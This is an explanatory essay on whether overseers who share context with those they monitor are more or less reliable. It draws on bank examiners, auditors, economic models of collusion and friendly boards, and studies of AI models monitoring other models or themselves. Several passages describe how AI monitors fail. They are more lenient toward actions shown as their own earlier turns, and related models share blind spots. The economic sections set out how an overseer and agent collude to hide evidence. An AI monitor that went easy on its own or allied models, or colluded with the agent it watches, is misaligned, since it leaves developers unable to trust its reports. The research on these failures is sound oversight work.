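# Whether overseers who share context with those they monitor are more or less reliable

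## What does it mean for an overseer to share context, and what would make it reliable?

An overseer is a person, body or AI model that checks how somebody else behaves and reports on it. Some overseers work beside those they check and others work at a distance, and American bank supervision has both. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 720 examiners for its 20 largest banks in March 2018, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Each team covers one bank, and some teams have desks inside it, where an examiner can ask a trader in person what a position is for. The examiner of a small community bank monitors it from elsewhere for part of the year. Under OCC guidance (2025), examiners run quarterly off-site analyses of a few financial indicators and rely, where appropriate,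 on reports from the bank.

A bank examiner who works inside the bank probably knows more about it than one who works outside. But she also eats lunch with the people she examines, hears their reasons every day, and may come to find them more convincing than they should be. The same worry applies to AI, because developers increasingly use one language model to supervise another, sometimes a copy of itself.

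Economists describe oversight as involving three parties. The agent is the person, firm or AI system being monitored. The overseer checks the agent's conduct and reports to the principal, who acts on the reports. The principal is the public in bank supervision, the shareholders in a company audit, and the developer in AI monitoring. The principal seldom sees the agent's conduct directly, so it needs an overseer but has trouble telling a good one from a bad one.

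### What an overseer can share with an agent

Shared context is whatever overseer and agent have in common. Between people it can be information, a workplace, or social and financial ties. These often go together, but an overseer can easily have one without another, so shared context varies in more than one way. A company director who went to school with the chief executive may know the business only through the papers the chief executive sends to the board. A factory inspector who arrived in town last week shares the workplace but has no friends there. Some regulators are funded by fees from the firms they regulate, which GAO counts among the threats to independence, so an official who has never set foot in a bank can still have a financial reason to please the banks.

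An examiner who spends all year in one bank learns that bank very well but sees little of how its competitors do the same thing. In 2013 the OCC commissioned an outside review of its work, and American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* reported the reviewers' concern that on-site examiners might get too close to management and be less likely to detect problems that run across several banks. Jonathan Fiechter, the former OCC official who led the review, wanted to bring examiners of different banks together in a shared space.

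Accountants have separate names for some of the risks of shared context. aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, a page for accountancy students, defines a familiarity threat as the danger that a long or close relationship makes an accountant too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. A self-review threat is the danger that an accountant fails to judge properly earlier work that she or a colleague at her firm did. An auditor who has never met the client's staff can still face a self-review threat if a colleague at her firm did the valuation she is checking.

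AI models can share two further things, their training and a conversation. Two models share training when they come from the same data, methods or developer, or, in the extreme case, when they are the same model doing two jobs. A monitor shares a conversation with an agent when it reads the agent's action in the same running transcript. Either can occur without the other. A fresh copy of a model can review work that it has no record of, and another company's model can pick up a transcript halfway through. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested how much the conversation matters by holding an action fixed and changing only the format in which the monitor received it. Telling the monitor in the prompt that the action was its own made it only very slightly more lenient. The effect was much stronger when the action appeared in one of the monitor's own earlier turns. Training was the same in both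 conditions, so it cannot explain the difference.

"Are close overseers more reliable?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies close in what respect.

### Detection times honest reporting

An overseer can be unreliable by failing to report wrongdoing to the principal (a miss) or by reporting wrongdoing that didn't happen (a false alarm). The two rates have to be considered together, because a useless overseer could avoid all misses by reporting everything, or all false alarms by reporting nothing.

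Misses break down further, because an overseer has to find the wrongdoing and then has to pass it on. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo built her definition of audit quality on this in 1981. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite it as one of the two most used definitions in the field: the joint probability that an auditor will "discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach". Write d for the chance of detection and r for the chance of an honest report once the overseer has detected something. Then

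chance that the principal learns of the wrongdoing = d × r

and the miss rate is one minus that. The formula does not assume that detection and reporting are independent, since r already refers only to cases the overseer has detected.

Take some invented numbers. A distant overseer detects 40% of wrongdoing and honestly reports 95% of what she detects. A close overseer detects 80% and reports 50%. Out of 100 wrongful acts:

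| | Distant overseer | Close overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Detected and reported | 38 | 40 |
| Detected but not reported | 2 | 40 |
| Never detected | 60 | 20 |

The close overseer reports slightly more cases than the distant one, 40 against 38. If her candour fell from 50% to 45%, she would report only 36, and if it rose to 60%, she would report 48. The two overseers are level when her candour is 47.5%. Closeness that doubles detection therefore increases the number of cases reported as long as it cuts the rate of honest reporting by less than half. Each percentage point of candour also has twice the effect in the close overseer, because it applies to 80 detected cases rather than 40.

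The two overseers end up almost level for different reasons, so what would improve one would do little for the other. If the distant overseer were perfectly honest, the principal would learn of only two more cases, because that overseer mostly needs to see more. The close overseer already knows about 40 cases that she does not report. Economists have modelled whether it is worth paying an overseer like her to report what she knows or cheaper to hire an outsider. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), for instance, the principal can use free internal auditors, who may collude, or pay external auditors, who do not.

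False alarms can change which overseer seems more reliable. Suppose that 900 innocent acts accompany the 100 wrongful ones, and that the distant overseer wrongly reports 5% of them while the close one, who knows the business, wrongly reports 1%. The principal then receives 83 reports from the distant overseer, of which 38 are true, and 49 from the close overseer, of which 40 are true. This large advantage for the close overseer is believable, because a sudden jump in lending to one customer looks alarming on a spreadsheet but less so to an examiner who knows that the customer is a hospital building a new wing. However, an overseer who excuses everybody also raises few false alarms, so a low rate could come from either knowledge or leniency. The only way to tell which is to check how many wrongful acts the overseer misses.

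The arithmetic leaves out at least two things. It treats all wrongdoing as equally serious, so a close overseer who reports 40 petty breaches and hides 40 serious ones still comes out ahead. It also fixes the number of wrongful acts at 100 no matter who is watching, although agents will presumably try less if they think the overseer is sharp, and may try more if they think she is a friend.

### Leniency, capture, collusion and correlated errors

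Several different things can pull down a close overseer's figures, and people tend to run them together.

Leniency is judging the same conduct more favourably than a neutral overseer would, and it doesn't require bad intent. A teacher who has watched a pupil struggle all term might give his essay a B where a stranger would give it a C, and sincerely believe he earned it. Leniency lowers r in the formula, though the word "honest" fits poorly here, because the teacher reports what she believes and still gives the principal the wrong picture.

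Capture is a more lasting state, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees or has adopted their outlook. An example is a restaurant inspector who cooked for twenty years, privately considers half the hygiene code unnecessary, and has stopped writing up violations of that half. GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence?* (2019) describes capture as generally subtler than bribery. It mentions staff who move between regulator and industry, and "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's views, usually through common education or experience. GAO's formal definition is narrower because it requires the interested parties to have done something to bring the capture about. It doesn't cover the former cook, because no restaurateur ever lobbied him. The wider sense is more useful, since the principal still doesn't get the inspector's report. Capture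 can reduce detection as well as reporting. GAO notes that regulators who depend on firms for data and specialised knowledge may become unable to look at that information sceptically.

Collusion is an agreement, or a tacit understanding, between overseer and agent to mislead the principal. For example, a building inspector approves wiring he knows is faulty, and in return the electrician renovates the inspector's kitchen for free. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two versions. In the standard version, the overseer looks, finds something, and agrees with the agent to misreport it, which lowers r. In the other, the agent pays in advance and the overseer stops looking, which lowers d. The second is probably harder to prove because there is no suppressed finding to uncover.

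Correlated errors are mistakes that overseer and agent tend to make on the same cases. If two sisters learned the same wrong spelling from their father, neither will catch it when proofreading the other's letters. This is entirely a failure of detection, with no sympathy or collusion involved, so incentives don't help. A sister paid double for every mistake she catches will still miss that word, and so will a third sister who learned the same spelling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the equivalent point about panels of AI judges, where averaging reduces the errors peculiar to each judge but cannot correct the ones they all make.

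Researchers can measure this in AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) took the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. It left out questions that either model got right because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Agreement well above that suggests a shared fault, although the measure can't distinguish this from a particularly tempting wrong option. The correlation was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors grow more similar as their capability rises.

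A principal may not gain a distant overseer by getting its monitor from a different company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. It tested preference judgements, whereas the 2025 work on correlated errors relied mainly on multiple-choice answers, so both results may be right for their own tasks.

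### Why the comparison is hard to measure

Counting what close overseers report can't settle whether they are better, because the principal sees only the number of true reports. That number is N × d × r, where N is the number of wrongful acts, d is the share that overseers detect, and r is the share of detected acts that they report. If the examiners at a bank file half as many findings this year as last, the bank may be breaking fewer rules, or the examiners may have stopped looking or become less willing to report what they find. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* addresses part of this problem for company accounts that later needed correcting.

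Good records would help separate d from r, since a finding that appears in an examiner's draft but not in the final letter was detected but not reported. But in 2019, GAO found that OCC policy required examination teams to delete drafts of key documents and did not require them to record the conversations with bankers that led to important decisions. GAO made nine recommendations, on documentation and other matters. The OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five.

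Researchers have studied audit quality for decades, but *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) still reports little agreement on what it is. Rajgopal and colleagues gathered specific allegations against auditors from the US securities regulator's enforcement releases and from lawsuits that courts did not dismiss. These allegations are concrete, but they cover only failures that somebody uncovered, so they miss auditors who hid problems well. The alternative is to judge auditors by the quality of the accounts they approve, but then an honest client can make a lazy auditor look good.

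Aobdia, an accounting researcher, favours having a third party re-inspect audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, reviews individual audits and assesses only whether the audit team did its job, so the client's honesty does not affect the result. This is an improvement, but the inspectors are all experienced former auditors. Their experience gives them the knowledge to do the work, and it is also the kind of common background that GAO associates with cultural capture.

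Overseers are also not assigned at random, which makes the effect of closeness hard to isolate. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, says that all large banks have resident examiners and that the largest have hundreds. That leaves no large bank without residents for comparison, and a community bank with an off-site examiner is a different sort of business. The resulting bias can go in either direction. If supervisors send more people to troubled banks, closeness will be associated with trouble, whereas if well-run firms tend to keep the same auditor for years, long acquaintance will look harmless.

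Better evidence comes from cases where an overseer moves for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct. For instance, the OCC makes the lead examiner at each large bank change banks every five years. Team leads have ten years, and GAO found that a move to another post at the same bank could count as a rotation. But rotation removes the examiner's friendships and knowledge of the bank at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison shows only the net effect. A newer change may be informative. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee. However, the limits are part of a wider push to narrow supervision, so if examiners report fewer findings afterwards, it will be hard to say how much of the fall is due to their spending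 less time at the banks.

Research on AI monitors avoids much of this problem. An experimenter who writes the wrongful actions herself knows N. She can also show the same monitor an identical action with and without the shared context, as *Self-Attribution Bias* did, whereas a bank examiner can't judge the same loan both with and without ten years of acquaintance. The drawback is that planted misconduct may look quite unlike that of a capable model trying to hide something. The advantage also disappears when the overseers are people. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff, has no known answers to check her judgments against and may depend on the company for her access, so her position is roughly that of a resident bank examiner.

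## When does a close overseer's knowledge outweigh the risk of collusion?

An overseer who detects 80 wrongful acts and reports only 40 presumably has a reason to keep quiet about the rest. Economists usually start by assuming that she earns more by staying silent. If so, the principal can make her more candid by paying her more to report. A close overseer may then be perfectly honest but expensive, and the choice between her and a distant one depends on whether her knowledge is worth the payment needed to keep her honest.

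Most economic work on this question builds on a model that the French economist Jean Tirole published in 1986 in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*.

### Tirole's three-tier model

The principal is like a factory owner, the overseer (Tirole's "supervisor") like an inspector, and the agent like a machine operator. The operator's output depends on how good his machine is and how hard he works. He knows how good the machine is before he decides how hard to work, but the owner sees only the output.

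Suppose 100 parts take six hours of work on a good machine and eight hours on a bad one. An owner who wants 100 parts from either machine has to offer eight hours' pay, because an operator with a bad machine won't accept less, and an operator with a good one can claim that his is bad. The operator with the good machine therefore gets two hours' pay for work he doesn't do. Economists call this an information rent, and he loses it as soon as the owner finds out that his machine is good.

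The inspector tries to find out which of two kinds of machine the operator has, and sometimes she succeeds. There are four possible situations, because the machine can be either kind and the inspector either knows which it is or doesn't. The operator knows both the kind of machine and whether the inspector has identified it. The inspector knows only what she has found, and the owner knows only the output and whatever the inspector reports.

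The overseer's findings are hard information, meaning evidence that she can hide but cannot forge. If she has found the machine's maintenance record, she can show it to the owner or hide it and claim she found nothing, but if she has found nothing, she has to say so.

In three of the four situations, nobody gains from a lie. When the inspector has found nothing, she has nothing to hide. When she can prove that the machine is bad, the operator wants the owner to see the proof because it justifies his eight hours' pay. He wants the proof hidden only when it shows that the machine is good, and he will then pay her up to two hours' wages to hide it. An inspector who takes such payments acts like the operator's lawyer, reporting all the evidence that helps him and none that hurts him.

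No court would enforce this side deal, but Tirole assumes the two can trust each other to honour it, perhaps because they will meet again. This deliberately pessimistic assumption makes collusion about as easy as it could be.

The owner can anticipate this bribery, and Tirole showed that the best contract never needs to tolerate it, even when stopping it looks expensive. Suppose hiding the record is worth 100 to the operator, and under some contract he would pay the inspector 60 to hide it and keep the other 40. The owner is then 100 poorer and has learned nothing. The owner can instead rewrite the contract so that the inspector gets 60 for showing the record and the operator gets 40 when she does. Both receive what the side deal would have given them, so they have no reason to make one. The owner pays no more than before and knows that the machine is good.

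The same trick works on any contract that would lead to collusion in the model. An economist looking for the best contract can therefore consider only contracts that leave the pair nothing to gain from a side deal. Economists call this the collusion-proofness principle.

As a result, nobody in the model ever pays a bribe. The threat of bribery still costs the principal money, through rewards for the overseer and changes to the agent's work, so the absence of bribes in such an organisation doesn't show that collusion is not a problem there. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Tirole (1985) argued that the collusion people observe understates its real effect because organisations design their incentives to restrict it.

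The principle has exceptions. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) describes a later model by Kofman and Lawarree in which some overseers are honest by nature and the principal can't tell which. If most are honest, it is cheaper to let the few dishonest ones take bribes than to pay every overseer a reward that only the dishonest ones need.

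### What honesty costs

A simplified version shows the trade-off between knowledge and collusion. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average amounts. The agent loses S if the evidence against him comes out, and the principal gains the same S. The overseer finds hard evidence with probability p, which plays the same role as the earlier detection rate d. A side payment of 1 is worth k to her, where k lies between 0 and 1. If k is 0.8, a payment that costs the agent 100 is worth 80 to her. The other 20 is lost because the two have to be careful, or because he pays in favours that she values less than cash.

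Once she has evidence, the agent will pay anything up to S to suppress it, and that payment is worth kS to her. She reports honestly if the principal's reward for evidence is at least kS. The principal pays the reward only when she produces something, so with probability p it recovers S and hands over kS:

expected gain = p(S − kS) = p(1 − k)S

Suppose S is 100, and compare an overseer who knows little and is hard to bribe with one who knows a lot and is easy to bribe.

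| | Distant overseer | Close overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding evidence (p) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Worth to her of a side payment of 1 (k) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Reward she needs (kS) | 10 | 80 |
| What the principal keeps from each find | 90 | 20 |
| Principal's expected gain | 27 | 14 |

The close overseer finds more than twice as much as the distant one, but the principal keeps so little of each find that it does better with the distant overseer. It would prefer the close overseer if her k were below about 0.61, where 0.7 × (1 − k) equals 0.27.

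At the current k, more knowledge would not make the close overseer a better choice than the distant one. Even if she found evidence every time, the principal would gain only 20, compared with 27 from the distant overseer. Whenever k is above 0.73, even an overseer who knows everything is worth less than this distant one. Reducing the close overseer's k helps immediately, and each reduction of 0.1 adds 7 to the principal's gain.

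If the principal offers no reward, the agent can buy any overseer whose k is above zero, even the distant one, because a bribe worth 10 is still better than nothing. But many people would turn down a bribe without being paid to. To account for this, suppose that neither overseer will lie for less than 15. The distant one is then honest without a reward, and the principal gains 30. The close one still needs a reward of 65, and the principal gains 24.5. So ordinary decency may be enough to keep a distant overseer honest but not a close one, even if the two are equally decent.

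### Where a high k comes from

Bribing with money is probably the least common way for an agent to reward an overseer. Tirole points out in a working paper that money leaves traces, so most rewards will take other forms. Workers can spare a foreman trouble by not striking or complaining. A defence contractor can later hire the official who dealt with it and say, perhaps truthfully, that she was the best candidate. Tirole also includes affection and respect, and takes examples from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and got a calmer workshop in return.

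These favours all need time. An agent can't credibly promise a quiet workshop next year to somebody who leaves on Friday. Tirole therefore expected long relationships to make collusion easier, and he used this to explain why organisations pay so much for consultants who often have poor access to inside information. The consultants will soon be gone, so the company's managers can offer them hardly anything. In the notation above, the client accepts a low p in exchange for a low k. Tirole gave the same explanation for anonymous journal referees, who deal with an author once and never meet them.

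He also asked why an overseer would collude with the agent below her rather than stay loyal to the principal above her, when she may have known both equally long. His main answer is that the agent can check whether she has kept her side of the bargain. For example, an operator who knows his machine is good soon notices whether the owner has found out. But when the inspector reports that she found nothing, the owner can't tell whether she was loyal.

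The formula can account for sympathy with a small change. Suppose the overseer is fond of the agent and values each unit he keeps at *a*. If she hides the evidence and he pays her nothing, she still gains *aS*. The reward then has to cover the larger of *aS* and *kS*, so an overseer who would never take a bribe can require as large a reward as one who would. The formula doesn't cover an overseer who sincerely thinks the agent did nothing wrong. She doesn't know she is concealing anything, so offering her a reward for evidence doesn't help.

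### What the short version leaves out

The formula assumes that the principal can't take money from an overseer who reports nothing. If it could, it could charge the close overseer 56 for the job, since she earns a reward of 80 in 70% of cases, or 56 on average. She would break even, and the principal would gain the full 70 from her, compared with 30 from the distant overseer on the same terms. The close overseer would then be the better choice at any k. Tirole's original model allows this sort of arrangement, and in it collusion costs the principal nothing as long as the overseer is risk-neutral.

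Few inspectors would accept the close overseer's terms without extra pay, since under the scheme she loses 56 whenever she finds nothing and gains 24 whenever she finds something. For modest gambles, the extra pay people want grows roughly with the square of the gap between the good and the bad outcome. The gap is 80 for the close overseer and 10 for the distant one, so if the two dislike risk equally, the close one wants about 64 times as much extra pay. The distant overseer therefore still costs much less to keep honest, but now because the job carries less risk.

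In the 1986 model, side payments lost no value in transfer, so k was in effect 1, and the cost came from the overseer's dislike of risk. Tirole's 1992 model, which the short version follows, uses a fixed k and an overseer who is risk-neutral but can't end up with less than nothing. This model is easier to work with, but it takes k as given. In an abstract for *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (1998), Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort report that the cost of side payments should depend on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the overseer's information and her attitude to risk. If so, p and k move together, and a principal can't improve the overseer's knowledge and assume that preventing collusion will cost the same as before.

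The original principal can also fight collusion by reducing what the agent gains from silence. If the factory owner asks for only 50 parts whenever there is no proof that the machine is good, the work takes three hours on a good machine and four on a bad one. The operator with the good machine then gains one hour's pay from silence instead of two, so the inspector's price falls by half. However, the owner loses output from every machine that really is bad.

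### Capture by interest groups

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole, applies the model to regulation, and its central idea is shrinking the stake. The principal is Congress, the overseer is a regulatory agency, and the agent is a monopoly that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes obtains hard evidence about those costs and can hide it to please an interest group, such as the firm or its customers.

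Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of a firm capturing its regulator should lead Congress to give the firm weaker incentives to cut costs. An electricity company that keeps 90 cents of every dollar it saves has a great deal to lose if Congress learns that its costs were low all along and cuts its prices. A company that keeps 20 cents has much less to protect, so it will spend less on capturing its regulator. It will also try less hard to save money, so some of the waste that people blame on weak regulation may result from protecting the regulator from capture.

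The model also helps explain why some groups have more influence than others. An interest group can use the agency only to hide information from Congress, so only groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance have a reason to influence the agency. Groups also differ in how easily they can reward it. A single firm with ten million dollars at stake can offer a regulator a job, whereas a million customers with ten dollars each at stake would first have to find one another.

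The model covers capture in GAO's narrower sense and leaves out cultural capture. Weakening the firm's incentives would do little to change a regulator's outlook.

### When the overseer can write whatever she likes

If an overseer's information is hard, the worst she can do is withhold it. Much of what close overseers know is soft, however. An examiner's feeling that a bank's management is out of its depth may be the most valuable thing she has learned in a year, but the principal can't verify it, and she could just as easily report the opposite.

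In 1986, Tirole argued that an overseer whose information is entirely soft is useless. She and the agent can pick whichever report earns them the most in total, then split the money. They will pick the same report no matter what she saw, so the principal learns nothing from it.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, found a gap in this argument: it assumes that the overseer and agent know everything relevant about each other. In their model, the agent's costs are either low or high, and only he knows which. The overseer gets a clue, which in one of their examples is right with a probability between one half and one. She then offers the agent a side deal that he can take or leave.

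The overseer doesn't know how much the agent would gain from a false report, so she may ask for too much. Suppose she thinks he would gain either 100 or 40, with equal chances. If she asks for 40, he always agrees and she gets 40. If she asks for 100, he agrees half the time and she gets 50 on average. So she asks for 100, and half the time there is no deal. In the model, the two bargain over the report as well as the money, but the effect is similar. They sometimes miss the outcome that would be best for them jointly, and the principal can design its contract to exploit this.

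Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that when the overseer's information is soft, the principal does best if it is only moderately accurate. The principal gains nothing from employing an overseer whose clue is worthless. The same is true if the clue reveals the agent's costs exactly, because she then knows exactly what to ask for and the two act as one person. With hard information and a fixed k, the principal's gain keeps rising with p. A resident examiner may therefore know too much for the principal's good when she relies on impressions, but not when she relies on documents.

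It also matters when the relationship begins. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, studied soft reports on how hard an agent works. They allow the overseer to misbehave on her own account, for example by threatening to accuse the agent falsely unless he pays. If she arrives after the work is finished, she can't affect his effort. Her report is then worthless, because she will write whatever earns her the most.

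The outcome can be better if the principal appoints the overseer before the agent starts work. The principal pays both of them more when the project succeeds by some public measure, such as whether it made money, so the overseer wants the agent to work hard. He won't if he expects her to blackmail him at the end, so she has reason to promise him fair treatment. Angelucci and Russo conclude that with soft information the overseer is useful if, and only if, the principal appoints her before the agent acts, while with hard information the timing makes no difference.

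This is one of the few results in this literature in which an early, continuing relationship between overseer and agent helps the principal. It holds only if the overseer can commit to her promise and everybody can observe the outcome reasonably soon. A building project might meet these conditions. A bank's loan book seems a worse fit, because bad lending can look like success for years.

The two papers also reach different conclusions about how far the principal can leave the agent to the overseer. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the principal loses nothing by dealing only with the overseer and letting her write the agent's contract. In Angelucci and Russo's model this is a mistake, because she would send in whichever report pays most. The first model concerns an agent's hidden costs and the second his hidden effort, so the results can both be true, but a principal who wants to apply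 either needs to know which problem it faces.

### When collusion costs nothing to deter

Hidden effort also makes a difference when the overseer has hard information, meaning evidence she can conceal but not forge. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied an overseer who has this kind of evidence about how hard the agent works, and found that the possibility of collusion adds nothing to the principal's costs.

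A simple case makes this plausible. The principal promises the close overseer 80 for proof that the agent has been shirking. The agent knows that she will take the 80 and report him, so he works. She then never has any shirking to prove, and the principal never pays the 80. In the factory case, however, an operator can't turn his good machine into a bad one, so evidence of good machines keeps turning up, and the owner has to pay for it each time.

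If the reward costs nothing, k no longer matters and the principal should choose the overseer most likely to find evidence. That reverses the ranking in the table. The formula p(1 − k)S measures what the principal recovers from agents who have something to hide. It omits the value of an overseer who stops them from acquiring anything to hide. Kessler concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring what agents do than by auditing what they privately know. For the same reason, closeness should be less of a worry when the overseer checks conduct that the agent can change.

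Deterrence is never that complete. Some agents misjudge the odds, and some don't realise that they are breaking a rule. Overseers also make mistakes. Che and colleagues model two workers and an overseer who is sometimes incompetent. When she is incompetent, she sees a random signal that is wrong three times out of four. A contract that rewards her for every negative report will then punish people who worked hard.

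Suppose the contract gives each worker good reason to work as long as the other does. An overseer's signal that both were idle is then almost certainly wrong, and the principal does better to pay both as if they had worked. Che and colleagues find that when the overseer's competence is middling, a contract that permits some collusion of this kind beats both a collusion-proof contract and having no overseer. The result disappears with a single worker, so it probably has little bearing on an examiner with one bank. Still, an overseer who reports less than she saw may sometimes be correcting a mistake.

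An agent can also pay the overseer in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel added such deals and a cost of monitoring to Tirole's model. They find that the principal can ignore these deals if monitoring is cheap and likely to find evidence. Otherwise, the principal has to widen the gap between what it pays the overseer for evidence and what it pays for a report without any.

In the short version, suppose looking costs the overseer c. Before she looks, the agent expects to lose pS, so he will pay her up to that amount not to look, and she also saves c. To make looking worthwhile, the reward has to rise from kS to kS + c/p. If looking costs the close overseer 7, her reward rises from 80 to 90 and the principal's gain falls from 14 to 7. The extra term c/p is small when looking costs little and usually succeeds, in line with what Bac and Kucuksenel found. It is large when an overseer has to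 work hard for a small chance of finding anything, as distant overseers often do.

### Ways to keep the knowledge and lower the price

The crudest response to collusion is to stop relying on the overseer's judgement. Tirole suggests in a working paper that this is why large organisations run on impersonal rules. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent but have no authority to excuse him, because a foreman with that authority could excuse absences in return for favours. Such a rule removes the opportunity for collusion, but it also discards the local knowledge that made the foreman useful. Economists have proposed at least three arrangements that try to keep that knowledge in use.

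Kofman and Lawarree propose keeping the informed internal auditor and sending an external one to check on her at random. The simplified model gives a rough idea of how often to check. Suppose that when the close overseer reports nothing, someone checks with probability q, and that she loses F if she is checked and was hiding evidence. The agent will now pay at most (1 − q)S for her silence, since that is what he expects to keep. She has no reason to accept if k(1 − q)S is no more than qF. If kS is 80, checking half of her empty reports is enough when F is 80, and checking one in five is enough when F is 320.

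The savings can be large. If an external check costs 50 and the principal checks half the empty reports, checking costs an average of 7.5. The principal no longer has to pay a reward of 80, so it keeps 62.5 of the 70 the close overseer finds, compared with 14 when it paid the reward and 27 with the distant overseer. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat included back-checks of this sort.

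This depends on several assumptions. The external auditor has to be honest, which Kofman and Lawarree simply assume. The internal auditor needs something to lose, which can be a job or a licence if she has no money. The most awkward assumption is that the external auditor can find what the internal one hid. If she succeeds only 30% of the time, like the distant overseer in the table, checking every empty report works only if the internal auditor stands to lose about 187. She must also be able to distinguish evidence her colleague hid from evidence her colleague missed. Otherwise, honest auditors will be punished for bad luck and will want compensation for the risk.

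In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang propose varying the overseer's pay at random and telling only her the amount. Their setting is a criminal investigation in which the suspect can bribe the investigator to destroy evidence. Because the suspect doesn't know how much she would earn by reporting him, he doesn't know how large a bribe to offer.

The principal can get more value from the close overseer, whose honesty cost 80, by making her reward random. It tosses a coin hidden from the agent and promises her slightly more than 40 for evidence if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can offer her slightly more than 50, which is worth as much to her as the larger reward, so she always accepts and he keeps a little under 50. Or he can offer a token amount, which she accepts only after tails, and keep almost 100 half the time. The token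 offer is slightly better for him, so he makes it, and she turns him in half the time. The principal then keeps about 60 in half the cases, an average of 30 each time she finds evidence, compared with 20 under the fixed reward of 80. Her value to the principal rises from 14 to 21. A lottery with many possible rewards can raise it to about 30, just enough to beat the distant overseer.

Even at its best, the lottery lets bribery suppress more than a quarter of the evidence. It also works only if the agent makes the bribe offers and can't find out what the overseer earns. The second condition seems doubtful when the overseer is close to the agent, which is the case where the principal wants help. She sees him every day and may easily convince him that her reward is high this month, perhaps by showing him her payslip.

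David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) considers an overseer who may not bother to look. When an agent behaves well, the overseer rarely has anything to find, so she can skip the check and report that all is in order. Rahman proposes that the principal secretly ask the agent to misbehave now and then, and pay the overseer for catching it. Airports do something similar when they hide a fake weapon in luggage to test whether screeners notice.

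If the principal rarely tests the overseer with planted faults, the payment for each catch has to be large. Suppose checking costs the overseer 1 a day, she catches 70% of faults, and the principal runs a test on one day in a hundred. To make checking worthwhile, she must be paid about 143 for each planted fault she catches, which averages 1 a day. She must also be unable to tell a test from a real fault, so the agent has to keep the tests secret. An operator who has lunch with his inspector every day could easily mention that tomorrow's fault is planted. A bribe also suggests that a fault is real, since an agent who offers her money to overlook it is probably not following the principal's instructions. To catch overseers who take bribes, the principal would have to arrange fake bribes too.

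All of these schemes treat the overseer's knowledge as something she either has or lacks. But a close overseer often knows more because the agent tells her things, as in theories of company boards where managers confide in friendly directors. An agent who learns that she now earns 80 for evidence against him will presumably tell her less. The reward would then keep her honest but lower her p, which has little room to fall in the example. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the principal's gain would drop from 14 to 10.

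## Do managers tell friendly directors more, and does it help?

Company directors learn most of what they know from the chief executive, who has a large say in what the board reads before each meeting. The shareholders are the principal, the directors are the overseers, and the chief executive is the agent, who partly controls how much the overseers can detect. If he tells friendly directors more than he tells tough ones, shareholders who appoint a tougher board may get one that knows less. Rewarding the directors for honest reports wouldn't make him tell them more.

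### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

Directors advise the chief executive and monitor him, and they use the same information for both. Suppose he wants to buy a rival company and has heard that its best engineers are about to leave. If he tells the board, a director who has faced this problem before may know how to keep them, but she may also vote against the purchase.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, from *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), shareholders choose how independent the board will be, the chief executive decides what to tell it, and the board then advises and monitors him with whatever information it has. If he shares more, he gets better advice, but the board also monitors him more intensively. He has more reason to withhold information from an independent board because it is a tougher monitor.

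A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this means for shareholders. If the chief executive shares his information, the board's advice is worth 10 to shareholders and 3 to him. But an informed board may overrule him, with probability m. If it does, shareholders gain another 20 and he loses 6, perhaps because he wanted to run a bigger company. He therefore shares his information as long as his expected loss, 6m, is no more than 3, so m can be at most one half. If he says nothing, the board learns the same information by itself 30% of the time and is otherwise no use.

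| Chance that an informed board overrules him (m) | Does he talk? | Shareholders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 10 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 20 |
| 0.6 | No | 6.6 |
| 1 | No | 9 |

The best board here is as tough as it can be without making the manager stop sharing information. If shareholders choose a slightly tougher board, they lose about two-thirds of their gain.

Less than full independence is best for them only under three conditions. First, the chief executive must have more to lose from being overruled than he gains from advice. If he lost only 2 by being overruled, he would talk to even the toughest board. Second, the advice must be worth something to him, or he would tell nothing to any board that might overrule him, and there would be no benefit in having a friendly one. Third, the board must have trouble learning things without him. The value of a fully independent board that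 he tells nothing is 30 multiplied by its chance of finding out by itself, so it is better than the friendly board when that chance is above two-thirds.

Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with dual systems like Germany's, where a supervisory board sits above a management board. Separating advising from monitoring could in principle remove the dilemma, because the manager could speak freely to advisers who have no power over him. This works only if the advisers don't repeat what he says, which leaves the monitors no better informed than before.

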